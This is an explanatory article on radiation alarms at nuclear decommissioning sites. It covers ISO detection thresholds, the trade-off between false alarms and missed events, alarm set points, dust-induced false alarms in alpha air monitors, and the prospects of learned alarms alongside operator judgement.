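# Learned Radiation Alarms at Nuclear Decommissioning Sites: Safety Requirements and Operator Judgement

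## Radiation monitoring at a site being dismantled

Decommissioning is the last stage in the life of a nuclear facility. Workers remove the remaining radioactive material, cut up the plant and clean or demolish the buildings, until the authorities can lift some or all of the controls on the site. The work is slow, and the United Kingdom has installations to decommission over the next 100 years (Crompton, Gamage and colleagues, 2018, *Alpha Particle Detection Using Alpha-Induced Air Radioluminescence*). Throughout, instruments around a site measure radiation and sound an alarm when a reading goes too high, and people decide what each alarm means. The alarms in ordinary use follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers have started to build alarms whose rules a computer works out from recorded examples.

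### Radiation, contamination and dose

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can damage cells in living tissue. Unstable atoms, or radionuclides, emit it as they decay. Alpha particles are heavy and stop within a few centimetres of air or in the dead outer layer of the skin. Beta particles, which are fast electrons, can cross metres of air. Gamma rays go through ordinary walls, and weakening them much takes lead or thick concrete.

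Activity is the rate at which a material decays. Its unit, the becquerel (Bq), is one decay per second. Dose describes a person's exposure and is measured in sieverts (Sv), or more often in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert. To calculate the effective dose, specialists take the energy absorbed per kilogram of each organ, multiply it by a factor for the type of radiation (alpha counts twenty times as heavily as gamma) and another for the organ's sensitivity, then add up the results. The usual limit for a worker is 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years.

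External exposure comes from a source outside the body, and it ends when the worker walks away or someone puts shielding in between. Contamination is radioactive material where it should not be, such as on a floor, on a glove or in the air. Once a worker has breathed it in, it keeps irradiating the body after the worker leaves the room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore counts an intake at its committed dose, which is the total dose the material will deliver over the following 50 years. According to the agency's guide to occupational radiation protection, people who handle sealed sources may need monitoring only for external exposure, and people who handle plutonium-239 only for internal exposure. Plutonium's alpha particles do a great deal of harm inside the lung but little from outside the body.

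The derived air concentration (DAC) is the working standard for airborne material. The IAEA assumes that a worker breathes 1.2 cubic metres of air an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or 2,400 cubic metres in total. The DAC is the largest allowable yearly intake divided by that volume. *Radioactive Aerosol Metrology, Pollutant Transfer & Measurement* (Dougniaux, 2024), a lecture for IRSN, then France's public expert body on radiation risks, gives the corresponding French limits as 0.18 Bq per cubic metre for plutonium-239 and 1,200 for caesium-137. The plutonium limit amounts to one decay every five or six seconds in a cubic metre of air, which is a very small amount to detect. A worker without a mask receives 0.01 mSv from an hour in air at that limit, and would reach the full yearly limit of 20 mSv after two hours at a thousand times that concentration.

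### The monitors and the people around them

Sites use several kinds of monitor, and some kinds give much more urgent alarms than others. The times below are approximate because each site sets its own in written procedures.

| Monitor | Hazard | How fast people must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Area gamma monitor | A sudden rise in external dose rate, for instance from a source that has left its shielding | At once: workers move away, and someone investigates from a distance |
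| Continuous air monitor | Radioactive particles in the air people breathe | At once: workers leave, and checks come afterwards |
| Criticality alarm | An accidental nuclear chain reaction in material such as plutonium or enriched uranium | Within seconds, with no checking first |
| Exit contamination monitor | Contamination on skin, clothing or tools | Before the person or object passes the barrier |
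| Discharge monitor, in a stack or drain | A release that could reach the public | Minutes to hours, depending on the size of the release |
| Hand-held survey meter | Contamination or a high dose rate at one spot | As soon as the person holding it notices |

The IAEA recommends permanently installed area gamma monitors with audible or visible alarms wherever the dose rate could rise suddenly without warning. It adds that the readings may be displayed in a control room so that staff can act promptly. Where the dose rate around a worker could change by, for example, a factor of ten, it also recommends a personal dosimeter with its own alarm. Criticality alarms are subject to stricter rules. A criticality hazard exists only where enough fissile material remains, so removing the fuel largely eliminates it.

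Much of the work on learned alarms concerns the continuous air monitor. A pump draws air through a filter, and a detector facing the filter counts the particles that the collected dust emits and measures their energies. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, complicates the measurement. Its decay products cling to dust, land on the same filter and also emit alpha particles, so the instrument has to estimate how much of the count is natural and subtract it. According to Dougniaux, when an alpha alarm sounds on a nuclear site, the area is evacuated, the radiation protection service verifies the alarm, and the incident is then declared to the authorities.

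Waiting before measuring a filter would solve the radon problem, since radon's short-lived decay products fade within hours and plutonium does not. The French utility EDF uses both delayed filter measurements and mobile monitors at its decommissioning sites, according to the IAEA's *Occupational Radiation Protection during the Decommissioning of Nuclear Installations* (2021). Staff change the filters of permanent air samplers daily and measure them after one day and again after eight. This method can detect between a hundredth and a tenth of a DAC. The mobile monitors, meant to catch fast, large rises, typically detect about one DAC. They can warn people in time but are ten to a hundred times less sensitive than the filter measurements, which give no result until the next day.

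A fixed sampler's position also matters, because it measures only the air that reaches it. The IAEA warns that doses calculated from such samplers can be too low, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, where a worker's own movements stir up dust. A silent monitor is therefore weak evidence that the air at the worker's face is clean. The silence may be a missed event, which means that the monitor fails to sound when there is a real hazard. A false alarm occurs when the monitor sounds but there is no hazard of the kind it is meant to detect.

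The licensee is the company that holds the legal permission to run the site and is responsible for its safety. Radiation protection technicians take measurements, monitor jobs and check alarms on its behalf. The regulator is the national authority that grants the permission, inspects the site and can stop the work. National rules draw on the IAEA's safety standards, which represent an international consensus but bind a state only in limited cases, such as operations that the agency assists. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards, including one on the design and use of systems that confine airborne contamination at nuclear worksites. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for instruments, which include a test of how well an air monitor compensates for radon.

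### What dismantling changes

In an operating plant, most of the contamination sits inside closed pipes and tanks, behind shielding that rarely moves. Dismantling opens the pipes and tanks and removes the shielding.

How much material gets into the air depends partly on the tool. The IAEA reports that crews usually cut small pipes with hydraulic scissors to avoid stirring up the loose contamination inside. A worker can run a gas torch from a distance, but it produces aerosols, fine particles that hang in the air. Scraping concrete and vacuuming up debris also raise dust, and even harmless dust can interfere with an air monitor.

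If the old ventilation no longer works or no longer meets current requirements, crews bring in movable ventilation units and build tents around the job. At Bradwell, a former power station in England, they can put up a containment tent within a few hours. This makes planning flexible, but it also means that air may take a different path through a room from one week to the next, so a monitor that was downwind of the cutting may not stay downwind.

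The background radiation also changes as waste packages collect near the work and later leave, because each one adds to the gamma radiation that nearby instruments register. Bradwell's waste building has high-density brick partitions partly to keep packages awaiting shipment from interfering with the monitoring. The IAEA asks for continuous assessment of the background at monitoring equipment and for attention to airflow.

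The mixture of radionuclides also changes, though less visibly. Cobalt-60, which is easy to measure, decays away over the years, while americium-241, an alpha emitter, builds up as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. During decommissioning the ratio of beta to alpha activity is often between 50 to 1 and 500 to 1, but the IAEA notes that it can be as low as 1 to 1. Alpha particles are hard to measure directly, but estimating alpha activity from beta and gamma measurements can be inaccurate if the estimate relies on a ratio established years earlier.

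Staff at the Bruce Power site in Canada did not screen air samples for alpha emitters, because they assumed that the historical ratios of beta-gamma to alpha activity still held. When an off-site laboratory measured the samples, the ratio in some places was 1 to 1, and calculations showed that about 557 workers had been exposed internally. Planners at Connecticut Yankee, a plant in the United States, examined their air samples at the outset and found far more alpha activity than the old records suggested. They applied a correction factor of 50 to the air limit for cobalt-60. An alarm set using the old ratio would have been badly wrong at either site, even if the instrument worked properly.

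Dismantling also changes who is there to respond to an alarm. An operating reactor has a control room staffed day and night. Once the fuel is gone, there is no reactor to control, and the control room is often removed during the work, so an alarm may reach only the people nearby or a technician who covers several jobs. Many of the workers are contractors, some of them new to nuclear sites, and the IAEA observes that technicians may be more used to routine surveys in stable conditions. It also warns managers not to assume that the risk to workers has fallen because the fuel is gone.

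For these reasons, the IAEA expects workplace monitoring to be more extensive during dismantling than during operation. Its checklist for planning a dismantling job includes changing the warning levels of dose-rate and air monitors where the job calls for it, so setting alarms is a recurring task at such a site.

### Fixed-rule and learned alarms

A fixed-rule alarm sounds when a measured or calculated value crosses a limit, by a formula that people wrote. Dougniaux describes one for air monitors. The instrument sorts alpha particles by energy into four windows. Plutonium would appear in window 1, where some of the counts from radon's decay products also land, and the other three windows serve to estimate that natural share. The rule assumes that, without plutonium, the ratio of window 1 to window 2 stays proportional to the ratio of window 3 to window 4. With R for the count in each window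 and c for a constant found by calibration:

net plutonium counts = R1 − c × R2 × (R3 ÷ R4)

The instrument converts the result into becquerels per cubic metre and compares it with the alarm level. A technician could do the calculation by hand and, if the answer looked odd, ask which assumption had failed.

A learned alarm uses a decision rule that a computer has fitted to example data. In *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection*, Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues (2023) emphasise that a machine learning algorithm learns its model from data and uses no pre-programmed rules. In the most common version, people first collect measurements and label them, for example as plutonium or as radon alone, to create the training data. The model begins as a large formula with many adjustable numbers. It is often a neural network, in which layers of simple units each weigh their inputs and pass on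 a result. A program runs the examples through the model, compares each output with its label and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The trained model can use the whole energy spectrum, including patterns for which nobody would have thought to write a formula, but it has no short equation that a technician could check.

Developers keep some of the data out of training and use it to test the model because, as Andresz and colleagues explain, a model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on other data. Even then, if all the data came from the same rooms in the same months, the test records resemble the training records, and a good score shows only that the model works in those rooms and months. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. This occurs when a model trained on data from clean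 filters is used with filters caked in concrete dust, or when a model trained on the radionuclide mixture of one building is used after the crew moves to the next.

Dismantling routinely produces such shifts. They also affect fixed rules, since the right correction for a clean filter is wrong for a dirty one, as Dougniaux shows for the formula above. But in that case the error lies in an identifiable constant that someone can measure again. Correcting a trained model usually takes more data, further training and new tests, and somebody first has to notice that the model has gone wrong.

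Learned methods came late to this field. In 2023, Andresz and colleagues found that most uses in radiation protection were still at the stage of theses and feasibility studies. Medical image reading was the main exception. A year later, Dougniaux presented a neural network trained on a very large database as an alternative to the four-window formula. Dougniaux called its early results "amazing", but they were unpublished at the time.

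Today a person responds to the alarm, whichever rule triggers it. The operator, the person who verifies an alarm or acts on it, may know that a crew next door began scraping a wall ten minutes ago, or that someone moved a waste drum at lunchtime. Operator judgement is this person's decision, based on the reading and the context, about whether the alarm is real and what to do. If a trained model separates real contamination from harmless dust more reliably than the old formula, a licensee will want to know how much of that decision it can hand over to the model, for which alarms, and what evidence a regulator should demand first.

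## What an alarm threshold decides

Radioactive decay is random, so a detector that measures the same material for two consecutive minutes will usually record a different count in each. An alarm sounds or stays silent based on such a count. Any rule for when it sounds, whether an engineer wrote it or a computer fitted it to data, will sometimes cause false alarms and sometimes miss material it should detect, so somebody has to choose how often to accept each kind of error.

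### Measurements, indications, alarms and trips

A measurement is the process of obtaining a value by experiment, and its result has an uncertainty. An indication is the figure on the instrument's display, such as 118 counts per minute, and does not by itself require anyone to act. An alarm compares that figure with a limit and sounds a horn or lights a lamp to prompt someone to act. An automatic trip acts without human approval, for instance by closing a drain valve.

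Air monitors at the West Valley demolition site in New York State give alarms in this sense. West Valley CTF's *Air Sampling and ECAM Alarms for CTF* (2023), a set of slides for the citizens' group that follows the work, describes the response to a "Level 3" alarm, in which people carry out every step after the horn sounds. Control-room staff verify the alarm and order the whole site to shelter. The crew stops demolishing and loading waste before anyone knows the cause, and leaves as the radiation control staff direct. Someone then removes the monitor's filter for analysis, to find out whether a faulty instrument or natural radioactivity caused the alarm.

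### The decision threshold and the detection limit

ISO's *Determination of the characteristic limits* (2025), also known as ISO 11929-1, is the international standard for judging whether a radiation measurement has detected anything. It is based on two values that are easy to confuse.

If a measured result exceeds the decision threshold, the person or program evaluating it decides that the effect in question, such as radiation beyond the background, is present. The false-alarm probability, α, is the probability that a result exceeds the threshold when the true value is zero.

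The detection limit applies to the true value, which nobody can observe directly. It is the smallest true value for which the probability of a result below the decision threshold is only β. The probability of missing a source exactly at the detection limit is therefore β. The monitor will miss weaker sources more often and stronger ones less often, so a claim that it "misses 5% of events" means little unless it gives the size of the events.

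When a result is below the decision threshold, ISO allows only the conclusion that the result cannot be attributed to the effect, not that the effect is absent. The standard describes α and β as "pre-selected", which means someone has to choose them before the calculation starts.

α is the probability of an alarm when there is nothing to find. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often there is something to find. One of the notes in the standard could lead readers to mistake α for that share, because it gives α as the probability of a wrong decision once a result exceeds the threshold. ISO corrected both definitions in the December 2025 edition, and it warns that other standards use the same words differently.

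ISO judges whether a method is good enough for its purpose by comparing its detection limit with a guideline value, the detection capability that legal, scientific or other requirements call for. The method passes if its detection limit is smaller than the guideline value.

### A monitor with a background of 100 counts a minute

Suppose a monitor records 100 background counts a minute on average, and that long experience has fixed this average precisely. Random counts of this kind have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average, here 10. A bell curve goes more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time, so for a false-alarm probability of 5%:

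decision threshold = 1.645 × √100 ≈ 16 net counts

"Net" means above the background, so the alarm sounds at about 117 counts in all. A source that adds exactly 16 counts on average would be missed about half the time, because its own counts scatter too. For the monitor to catch a source 95% of the time, the source must add s counts, where:

s = 16.4 + 1.645 × √(100 + s), which gives s ≈ 36

If the technician had measured the background for only one minute, its uncertainty would also have to be included, and the two figures would rise to about 23 and 49.

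A 5% false-alarm probability may be acceptable for a single laboratory sample, but a monitor that decides every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year and would give about 26,000 false alarms at that rate. If the licensee reduces α to 1 in 100,000, false alarms fall to about five a year, but the threshold rises to about 43 net counts, and a source must add about 64 counts to be detected 95% of the time.

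A site with forty such monitors would still have about 210 false alarms a year. If two real events occur in that year and the monitors catch both, 210 of the 212 alarms are false. That is more than 99%, even though the monitors are working as designed, with a false-alarm probability (α) of 0.001%. For half the alarms to be real, the licensee would have to reduce α to about 1 in 10 million.

The table shows what forty monitors would do at four settings. The last column gives the chance of detecting an event that adds 50 counts in one minute.

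| False-alarm probability per decision | Threshold (net counts) | Detection limit (net counts, 95%) | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a 50-count event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 36 | 1,050,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 | 58 | 2,100 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 | 64 | 210 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 48 | 69 | 21 | 58% |

On these figures, a licensee can remove nine out of ten false alarms by raising the threshold only from 43 to 48. But the figures rely on a bell curve, which underestimates the probability of very high counts. An exact calculation for random counts with an average of 100 gives a false-alarm probability of about 3 in 100,000 at the threshold of 43. This is three times the intended value and means more than 600 false alarms a year instead of 210. The correction hardly matters at the 5% setting, but at stricter settings the result depends more on rare readings,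 which the designer usually knows least about.

Background radiation also varies, which matters more in practice. Bandstra, Abgrall and colleagues (2023), in *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors*, dealt with this for detectors mounted on traffic poles in American cities. They chose to accept one false alarm every eight hours. With a count every second, that is one in 28,800 decisions, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.978 standard deviations on a normal distribution. Their software compares each count with running averages of the recent background, one over 30 seconds and one over two hours, and leaves suspicious counts out of the averages so that a source does not become part of the background. It attributes a rise that stands out only against the two-hour average to rain, which washes radon's decay products out of the air. This is sensible on a street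 corner, but at a dismantling site a slow leak could produce a similar rise and be mistaken for rain.

A learned alarm also needs a threshold. A neural network typically produces a score, and someone chooses the score at which the alarm sounds. ISO's definitions don't rule this out, because the standard allows a computer algorithm in place of an explicit formula for evaluating a measurement. Theory gives the spread of results for a simple count when no source is present, but developers have to estimate the spread of a network's scores from recorded data. If α is 1 in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 source-free minutes would probably contain no readings above the threshold. The estimate also holds only while conditions at the site resemble those in the recorded data.

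### Longer counts and later warnings

A licensee can lower the detection limit without accepting more false alarms by counting for longer. Over ten minutes, the monitor in the example expects 1,000 background counts with a standard deviation of about 32, or about 3% of the background, compared with 10% before. With α still at 1 in 100,000, the detection limit for a steady source falls from 64 to about 19 counts a minute above background. Each monitor also checks for an alarm a tenth as often, so forty monitors give about 21 false alarms a year.

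Long counts are better for detecting weak, steady sources, but the warning comes up to ten minutes later and the monitor can miss short events. A burst that adds 64 counts within one minute has a 95% chance of setting off the one-minute alarm. In a ten-minute count, the threshold is about 135, and the same burst sets off the alarm less than 2% of the time.

An air monitor with a fixed filter loses less in this way, because plutonium dust that lands on the filter stays there and keeps adding counts. ISO's technical report *Evaluating the performance of continuous air monitors* (ISO/TR 22930, 2020) evaluates such instruments by the lowest concentration they can detect at an acceptable false-alarm rate and by their response time, usually the time the reading takes to reach 90% of its final value after a sudden change. Ideally both would be low, "but unfortunately these two criteria are in opposition".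 The second part of the report, on monitors that measure air as it flows through and collect nothing, repeats the warning.

For long-lived materials such as plutonium, the monitor works out the concentration from how fast the filter is becoming more radioactive:

concentration = (count rate now − count rate one interval ago) ÷ (detector efficiency × sampling correction × air flow × interval)

The response time then depends on how long each count lasts and how far apart in time the two counts are. If both times are one minute, ISO calculates a response time of 1.6 minutes. If both are ten minutes, it is 15.5 minutes, and if both are an hour, it is 93 minutes. These values assume smooth count rates and leave out the software's processing time.

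At a thousand times the derived air concentration (DAC), or about 10 mSv an hour, a worker without a mask who stayed until the reading reached 90% of its true value would receive about 0.3 mSv with the fastest of these settings, 2.6 mSv with the middle one and more than 15 mSv with the slowest. A release that large would cross any sensible alarm level well before the reading settled. For a release only slightly above the alarm level, the alarm would sound only after most of the delay, but the worker's dose rate would be much lower.

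If a puff of dust ends before the monitor's response time has passed, the display never shows the true peak concentration. ISO shows, however, that the monitor still measures the total correctly if it adds up the concentration over time. That total determines how much a person in that air has inhaled, which is a good reason to base an alarm on accumulated exposure as well as current concentration.

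### From a dose limit to an alarm level

The threshold described so far only shows whether there is anything beyond the background. A site also has to decide how much is enough to stop work. Sites usually measure this in DAC-hours, or the concentration as a multiple of the DAC, multiplied by the hours of exposure. A full year's allowance is 2,000 DAC-hours. According to the US Department of Energy's definition, *Alarm Set Point*, an air monitor's set point usually corresponds to a concentration averaged over time, such as a number of DAC-hours, which staff convert into a count rate by calculating how fast material builds up on the filter.

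eCFR's *Air monitoring*, part of the US federal code, requires monitoring where a person is likely to receive 40 DAC-hours or more in a year, 2% of the annual allowance. For alarms, the department's 1994 manual recommended more sensitive monitors, able to measure 8 DAC-hours, or one DAC averaged over eight hours, under laboratory conditions. *Minimum detectable activity and false alarm rate relationships*, a technical report from the Inhalation Toxicology Research Institute in New Mexico, cites this recommendation. The institute was working on practical set points for different radon levels, because the background in a real room differs from that in the laboratory.

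Whether a monitor meets such a figure can depend on the false-alarm rate its owner chooses. Suppose the monitor with 100 background counts draws two cubic metres of air an hour and registers a quarter of the decays on its filter. At the French plutonium limit of 0.18 Bq per cubic metre, each DAC-hour puts 0.36 Bq on the filter and adds 5.4 counts a minute. With a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the detection limit of 36 counts corresponds to about 7 DAC-hours, and the monitor passes. With α at 1 in 100,000, the limit rises to about 12 DAC-hours, and it fails. Ten-minute counts would lower that limit to under 4 DAC-hours, but the warning would come later.

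ISO/TR 22930 uses two alarm levels, one based on statistics and the other on protection. The statistical level, S0, is normally the lower. It is the lowest accumulated exposure at which an alarm can be set with an acceptable false-alarm rate, so it depends on how well the instrument performs. The protective level, S1, is based on the "potential missed exposure", the largest exposure that the site can accept not noticing. The true exposure may be higher than the reading, so ISO sets S1 low enough that the upper end of the uncertainty range just reaches this acceptable amount. The site chooses the amount, which must be below the legal limits, by the principle that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable or practicable. If S1 were below S0, the instrument could not protect people to the chosen standard without too many false alarms, and the site would need a better monitor, a longer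 count or a different standard.

The calculation from dose to alarm level contains many assumptions, which can become inconsistent with one another over time. Rishel and Barnett (2021), in *Analysis and Recommendation of Alpha-Beta Continuous Air Monitor Alarm Setpoints*, re-examined the alarm on the exhaust stack of a radiochemistry laboratory at Hanford, in Washington State. The original derivation began with a dose of 0.02 mSv to the most exposed member of the public, a fifth of the yearly limit for such releases. It assumed plutonium-239, a release lasting two hours and weather that disperses it poorly. After accounting for the air flow, losses in the sampling pipe and the detector's efficiency, the derivation gave about 10 alpha counts per second in a ten-minute count, and the laboratory set the alarm at 5.

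New software in 2006 introduced a set point that was used for fifteen years, equivalent to about 100 counts a second after background and radon were subtracted. The earlier total had included an allowance for radon from the laboratory's own experiments, but the new calculation subtracted only natural radon, so most of that allowance became part of the permitted plutonium signal. The counting time also fell from ten minutes to one, so a release had to be ten times as fast to produce the same rise on the filter in that time. On the original assumptions, the alarm would sound only for a release that gave a dose of about 1.9 mSv or more, over ninety times the intended dose.

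Rishel and Barnett nevertheless recommended keeping the set point. They argued that only a fire could plausibly release so much over two hours, and that its heat would carry the material upwards. Assuming average rather than worst-case weather reduced the estimated dose to about 0.03 mSv, and less pessimistic figures for losses in the pipe and filter reduced it further. They also applied a 31% lower set point to five years of records. The alpha concentration alarm would have sounded for 1,654 minutes instead of 622, but the number of days with an alarm would have risen only from 45 to 49. Most of the additional alarms would have come from work that had already set off the alarm that day, and many of the existing ones came from radon released by experiments.

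The measured doses from the stack were less than a millionth of the yearly limit, so the recommendation is hard to fault on safety grounds. But the set point stayed the same while the assumption behind it changed from worst-case to average weather. Counting statistics cannot be used to decide which weather an alarm should be designed for.

### Choosing between misses and false alarms

A site's operating point is the pair of error rates it accepts. In the table above, raising the false-alarm probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 increases the chance of catching a 50-count event from 73% to 85%. With two such events a year, forty monitors would catch one more event about every four years and give about 7,500 more false alarms in that time.

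Statistics can show how many more false alarms a site would get for each extra event it detects, but someone has to decide whether that trade is worth making, which depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If the event is a little caesium dust well below the limits, hardly anyone would evacuate a building thousands of times to catch one more. If it is a plutonium release that could give a worker a year's dose in two hours, a licensee might accept many more false alarms, though probably not 7,500. The licensee would more likely pay for a better instrument or put the crew in masks.

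Missed events and false alarms also affect different people. A missed event harms the worker who breathes the dust. A false alarm loses the licensee working time, but it also sends workers hurrying out in protective suits, and people who have answered two hundred false alarms may answer the next alarm more slowly. A licensee that weighs only lost hours will choose a higher threshold than the crew would. This is one reason a regulator may want to see how the licensee chose the threshold, as well as the threshold itself.

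A detector that separates plutonium from radon more cleanly, whether learned or not, can reduce both misses and false alarms. Raising the threshold on any detector also reduces false alarms, but it increases misses. A report that a neural network gives 90% fewer false alarms therefore means little until its developers also give the miss rate for events of a stated size, which takes many test events to establish. In the forty-monitor example, raising the threshold by five counts cuts false alarms by the same 90%, but it lowers the chance of catching a 50-count event from 73% to 58%.

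## False alarms in air monitors and a learned alternative

The false alarms calculated so far come from random scatter in the counts. An air monitor at a dismantling site can also give a false alarm because it subtracts the wrong amount of natural radioactivity. Counting for longer reduces the scatter but does not correct this error. Ordinary dust is a common cause of the error at such sites.

### From air to alarm

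An air monitor's filter collects dust from the room, radioactive or not. Alpha particles lose energy in anything they cross, and some of the dust lodges deep inside a fibrous filter. In an example from Dougniaux, this makes the monitor underestimate the activity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Alpha monitors therefore generally use a membrane, a thin plastic film that keeps the dust on its surface. A piece of filter usually stays in place for a day at most.

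A silicon detector faces the filter across a narrow gap. Each alpha particle that hits it produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the particle's remaining energy. The electronics sort the pulses by size, typically in three-second steps, and build up an energy spectrum, a histogram of how many particles arrived at each energy.

An alpha particle's energy indicates which isotope emitted it. Plutonium-239 emits alpha particles of about 5.2 million electronvolts (MeV), and americium-241 of about 5.5 MeV. Radon's decay products include polonium-218, which emits them at 6.0 MeV, and polonium-214, at 7.7 MeV. Particles lose energy in the air gap before the detector, and those that cross it at a slant lose more, so each isotope produces a peak with a tail on its low-energy side instead of a sharp line. The tail of polonium-218 runs into the range where plutonium would appear, so the monitor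 has to subtract radon's contribution.

The monitor's software subtracts its estimate of that tail, converts the remaining counts into a concentration and compares the result with the alarm level.

### Natural radioactivity on the filter

Dougniaux gives two limits for radon with its decay products on different slides, 200 and 600 Bq per cubic metre, and a limit of 0.18 Bq per cubic metre for plutonium-239. Either radon limit is more than a thousand times the plutonium limit. The limits differ because plutonium in the lung keeps irradiating it for decades, whereas radon's short-lived products decay within hours.

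Suppose that each of these short-lived products is present at 20 Bq per cubic metre, well under either limit, and that the pump draws two cubic metres an hour. After an hour in air that also contains plutonium at its limit, the filter holds 0.36 Bq of plutonium and about 35 Bq of polonium. About 32 Bq of the polonium is polonium-214, whose energy is high enough to keep most of its counts out of the plutonium range. The other 3 Bq is polonium-218, still eight times the plutonium activity. If 5% of the polonium-218 counts fall into the plutonium range, they amount to about 40% of the plutonium signal there.

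The polonium levels off after about three hours, when it decays as fast as it arrives, while the plutonium keeps building up. This makes plutonium easier to detect later in the day, but a monitor meant to warn people must also work in the first minutes.

### The four-window formula on a dusty filter

A shorter version of the four-window formula shows where the subtraction can fail:

artificial alpha counts = R1 − K × R2

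R1 is the total count in the plutonium window, and R2 is the count in the window around the polonium-218 peak. K is the number of tail counts to expect for each count in the peak. The full formula calculates K as c × (R3 ÷ R4), where R3 is the count in the window covering the polonium-214 tail and R4 is the count in the window covering the polonium-214 peak. This assumes that whatever stretches one tail also stretches the other. Many monitors use a simpler calculation. According to Hoarau, Dougniaux and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the coarse indoor non-radioactive aerosols*, the algorithm often relies on a constant parameter.

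Suppose someone has found K from measurements on a clean filter. When dust lands on the filter, some alpha particles pass through it and reach the detector with less energy. Their counts move from the peak to the tail. R1 rises and R2 falls slightly, although the room contains no plutonium and no more radon than before.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. K is 0.05, and the alarm sounds above 44 net counts, which gives a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 100,000 on a clean filter.

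| Filter | R1 | R2 | R1 − 0.05 × R2 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no plutonium | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | No |
| Dusty, no plutonium | 160 | 1,940 | 63 | Yes |
| Clean, plutonium adds 63 counts | 163 | 2,000 | 63 | Yes |

The dust has moved only 60 counts, 3% of the polonium-218 peak, but the formula gives the same result as for real plutonium. Allowing for random scatter, the dusty filter would set off the alarm in about 93% of counts. In a count ten times as long, the false signal would grow to 630 while the threshold would rise only to about 138, so the alarm would almost certainly go off.

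The correct K for the dusty filter is 160 ÷ 1,940, or about 0.082. A technician who entered that value would stop these false alarms but create a worse problem after the next filter change. The monitor would then subtract 165 counts from a true background of 100, so plutonium would have to add 65 counts before the result reached zero.

The full formula is more accurate for dusty filters than a constant K because dust also raises R3 ÷ R4, but it is exact only if dust stretches both tails in the same proportion. There is reason to doubt this. Polonium-218 has a half-life of three minutes, so nearly all of it on the filter landed within the last 15 minutes, on or among the newest dust. Much of the polonium-214 comes from atoms that landed earlier and may now lie beneath newer dust.

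### Three weeks at Brennilis

EDF is dismantling Brennilis, a former nuclear power plant in Brittany. Staff at sites like this often saw alpha alarms that were not caused by artificial radioactivity, and the usual explanation was a large amount of radon in the air. In their 2016 study *Results from a measurement campaign in dismantling nuclear sites*, Dougniaux, Monsanglant-Louvet and colleagues checked this explanation on site.

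For three weeks they recorded all the parameters of the monitor in use there, a Mirion ABPM203M. They measured the dust with an optical counter, the Fidas Mobile, which sizes particles by the light they scatter, and with an Andersen impactor, which sorts particles by size onto a series of plates. Two more instruments, an AlphaGuard and a BWLM-PLUS-S, measured radon and its decay products independently of the monitor.

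The monitor's reading for artificial alpha activity rose repeatedly and crossed the alarm threshold six times. Every peak coincided with a marked rise in the mass of airborne dust and in particle size, with the median diameter by mass exceeding 10 micrometres. Most of these rises came from cleaning, which stirred up particles that had settled on the work area. Electron microscope images confirmed that the monitor's filters had collected particles larger than 10 micrometres. None of the alarms matched a change in radon or its decay products. The filter never seemed clogged, and ambient conditions were fairly stable and unrelated to the alarms.

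Dougniaux and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for the false alarms. The first is that the monitor may not compensate for polonium-210, which emits alpha particles of 5.3 MeV, almost the same energy as plutonium's. Radon decays to polonium-210 through lead-210, which has a half-life of 22 years, so old dust can contain polonium-210 even when there is little radon in the room. The second is that coarse dust distorts the spectrum, and a sudden cloud of it does so too quickly for the monitor's algorithm to adjust.

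Radon could not have directly caused these alarms, but the match with dust is also compatible with real contamination. Cleaning at a former reactor can stir up contaminated dust, which would produce the same combination of alpha counts and coarse particles. Dougniaux and colleagues treat the alarms as false, but their short account mentions no laboratory analysis of the filters for plutonium. Such an analysis, done after radon's short-lived products had decayed, could have both ruled out contamination and tested the polonium-210 hypothesis.

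### Clean dust on a test bench

A laboratory can avoid this ambiguity by using dust that is known to be clean. IRSN researchers could send air with known amounts of radon and dust through a monitor on the ICARE test bench at Saclay, near Paris. Gwenaël Hoarau used the bench for a doctoral thesis on false alarms at dismantling sites, completed in 2020.

An IRSN article, *Numerical Simulation of a CAM-Measured Spectra Influenced by Coarse Aerosol* (2022), describes one of these experiments. The monitor sampled air with a steady level of radon products for two hours. The experimenters then released a burst of alumina powder with a particle diameter of 5.7 micrometres. Its concentration reached 7.5 mg per cubic metre in less than two minutes, and the monitor sampled the same radon for another two hours. Only 1.4 mg of alumina collected on the filter, about 3.5 million grains that covered roughly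 4% of its surface. Even so, the tails of the peaks changed visibly, especially that of polonium-214.

Dougniaux's lecture shows a test with more dust, in which about 7 mg collected on the filter and the monitor went into alarm. The alarm was false because the bench supplied only radon products and non-radioactive alumina powder. This supports the second Brennilis hypothesis, since fresh alumina is unlikely to contain the polonium-210 that builds up in old dust. Polonium-210 could still contribute to alarms at a real site.

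Hoarau and colleagues then measured how dust affects the background in the plutonium window. They used dust with four size distributions and found that the background rose with the mass of dust on the filter. The rise followed at least two trends depending on the size of the dust particles, which they explain by how deeply the natural radioactive particles penetrate the dust layer. Their main conclusion is that the background is not proportional to the amount of radon products, although current monitors assume it is. Weighing the dust would therefore not be enough to correct K, because the correction also depends on how coarse the dust is.

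The 2022 IRSN article describes a computer simulation of the distortion that tracked 200,000 alpha particles from the filter to the detector. The first model treated the dust as an even layer of alumina mixed with air. It put far too many particles at low energies, because the 3.5 million grains were scattered and did not form an even layer. A second model, which placed every grain separately as a sphere, worked much better. It matched best when half of the alpha particles started from the filter and half from the surfaces of the grains, although the grains made up only 13% of the accessible surface. Natural radioactivity apparently collects on coarse dust more than its area would suggest. The match is very close, but it covers a single experiment, and the half-and-half mixture was chosen because it fitted best.

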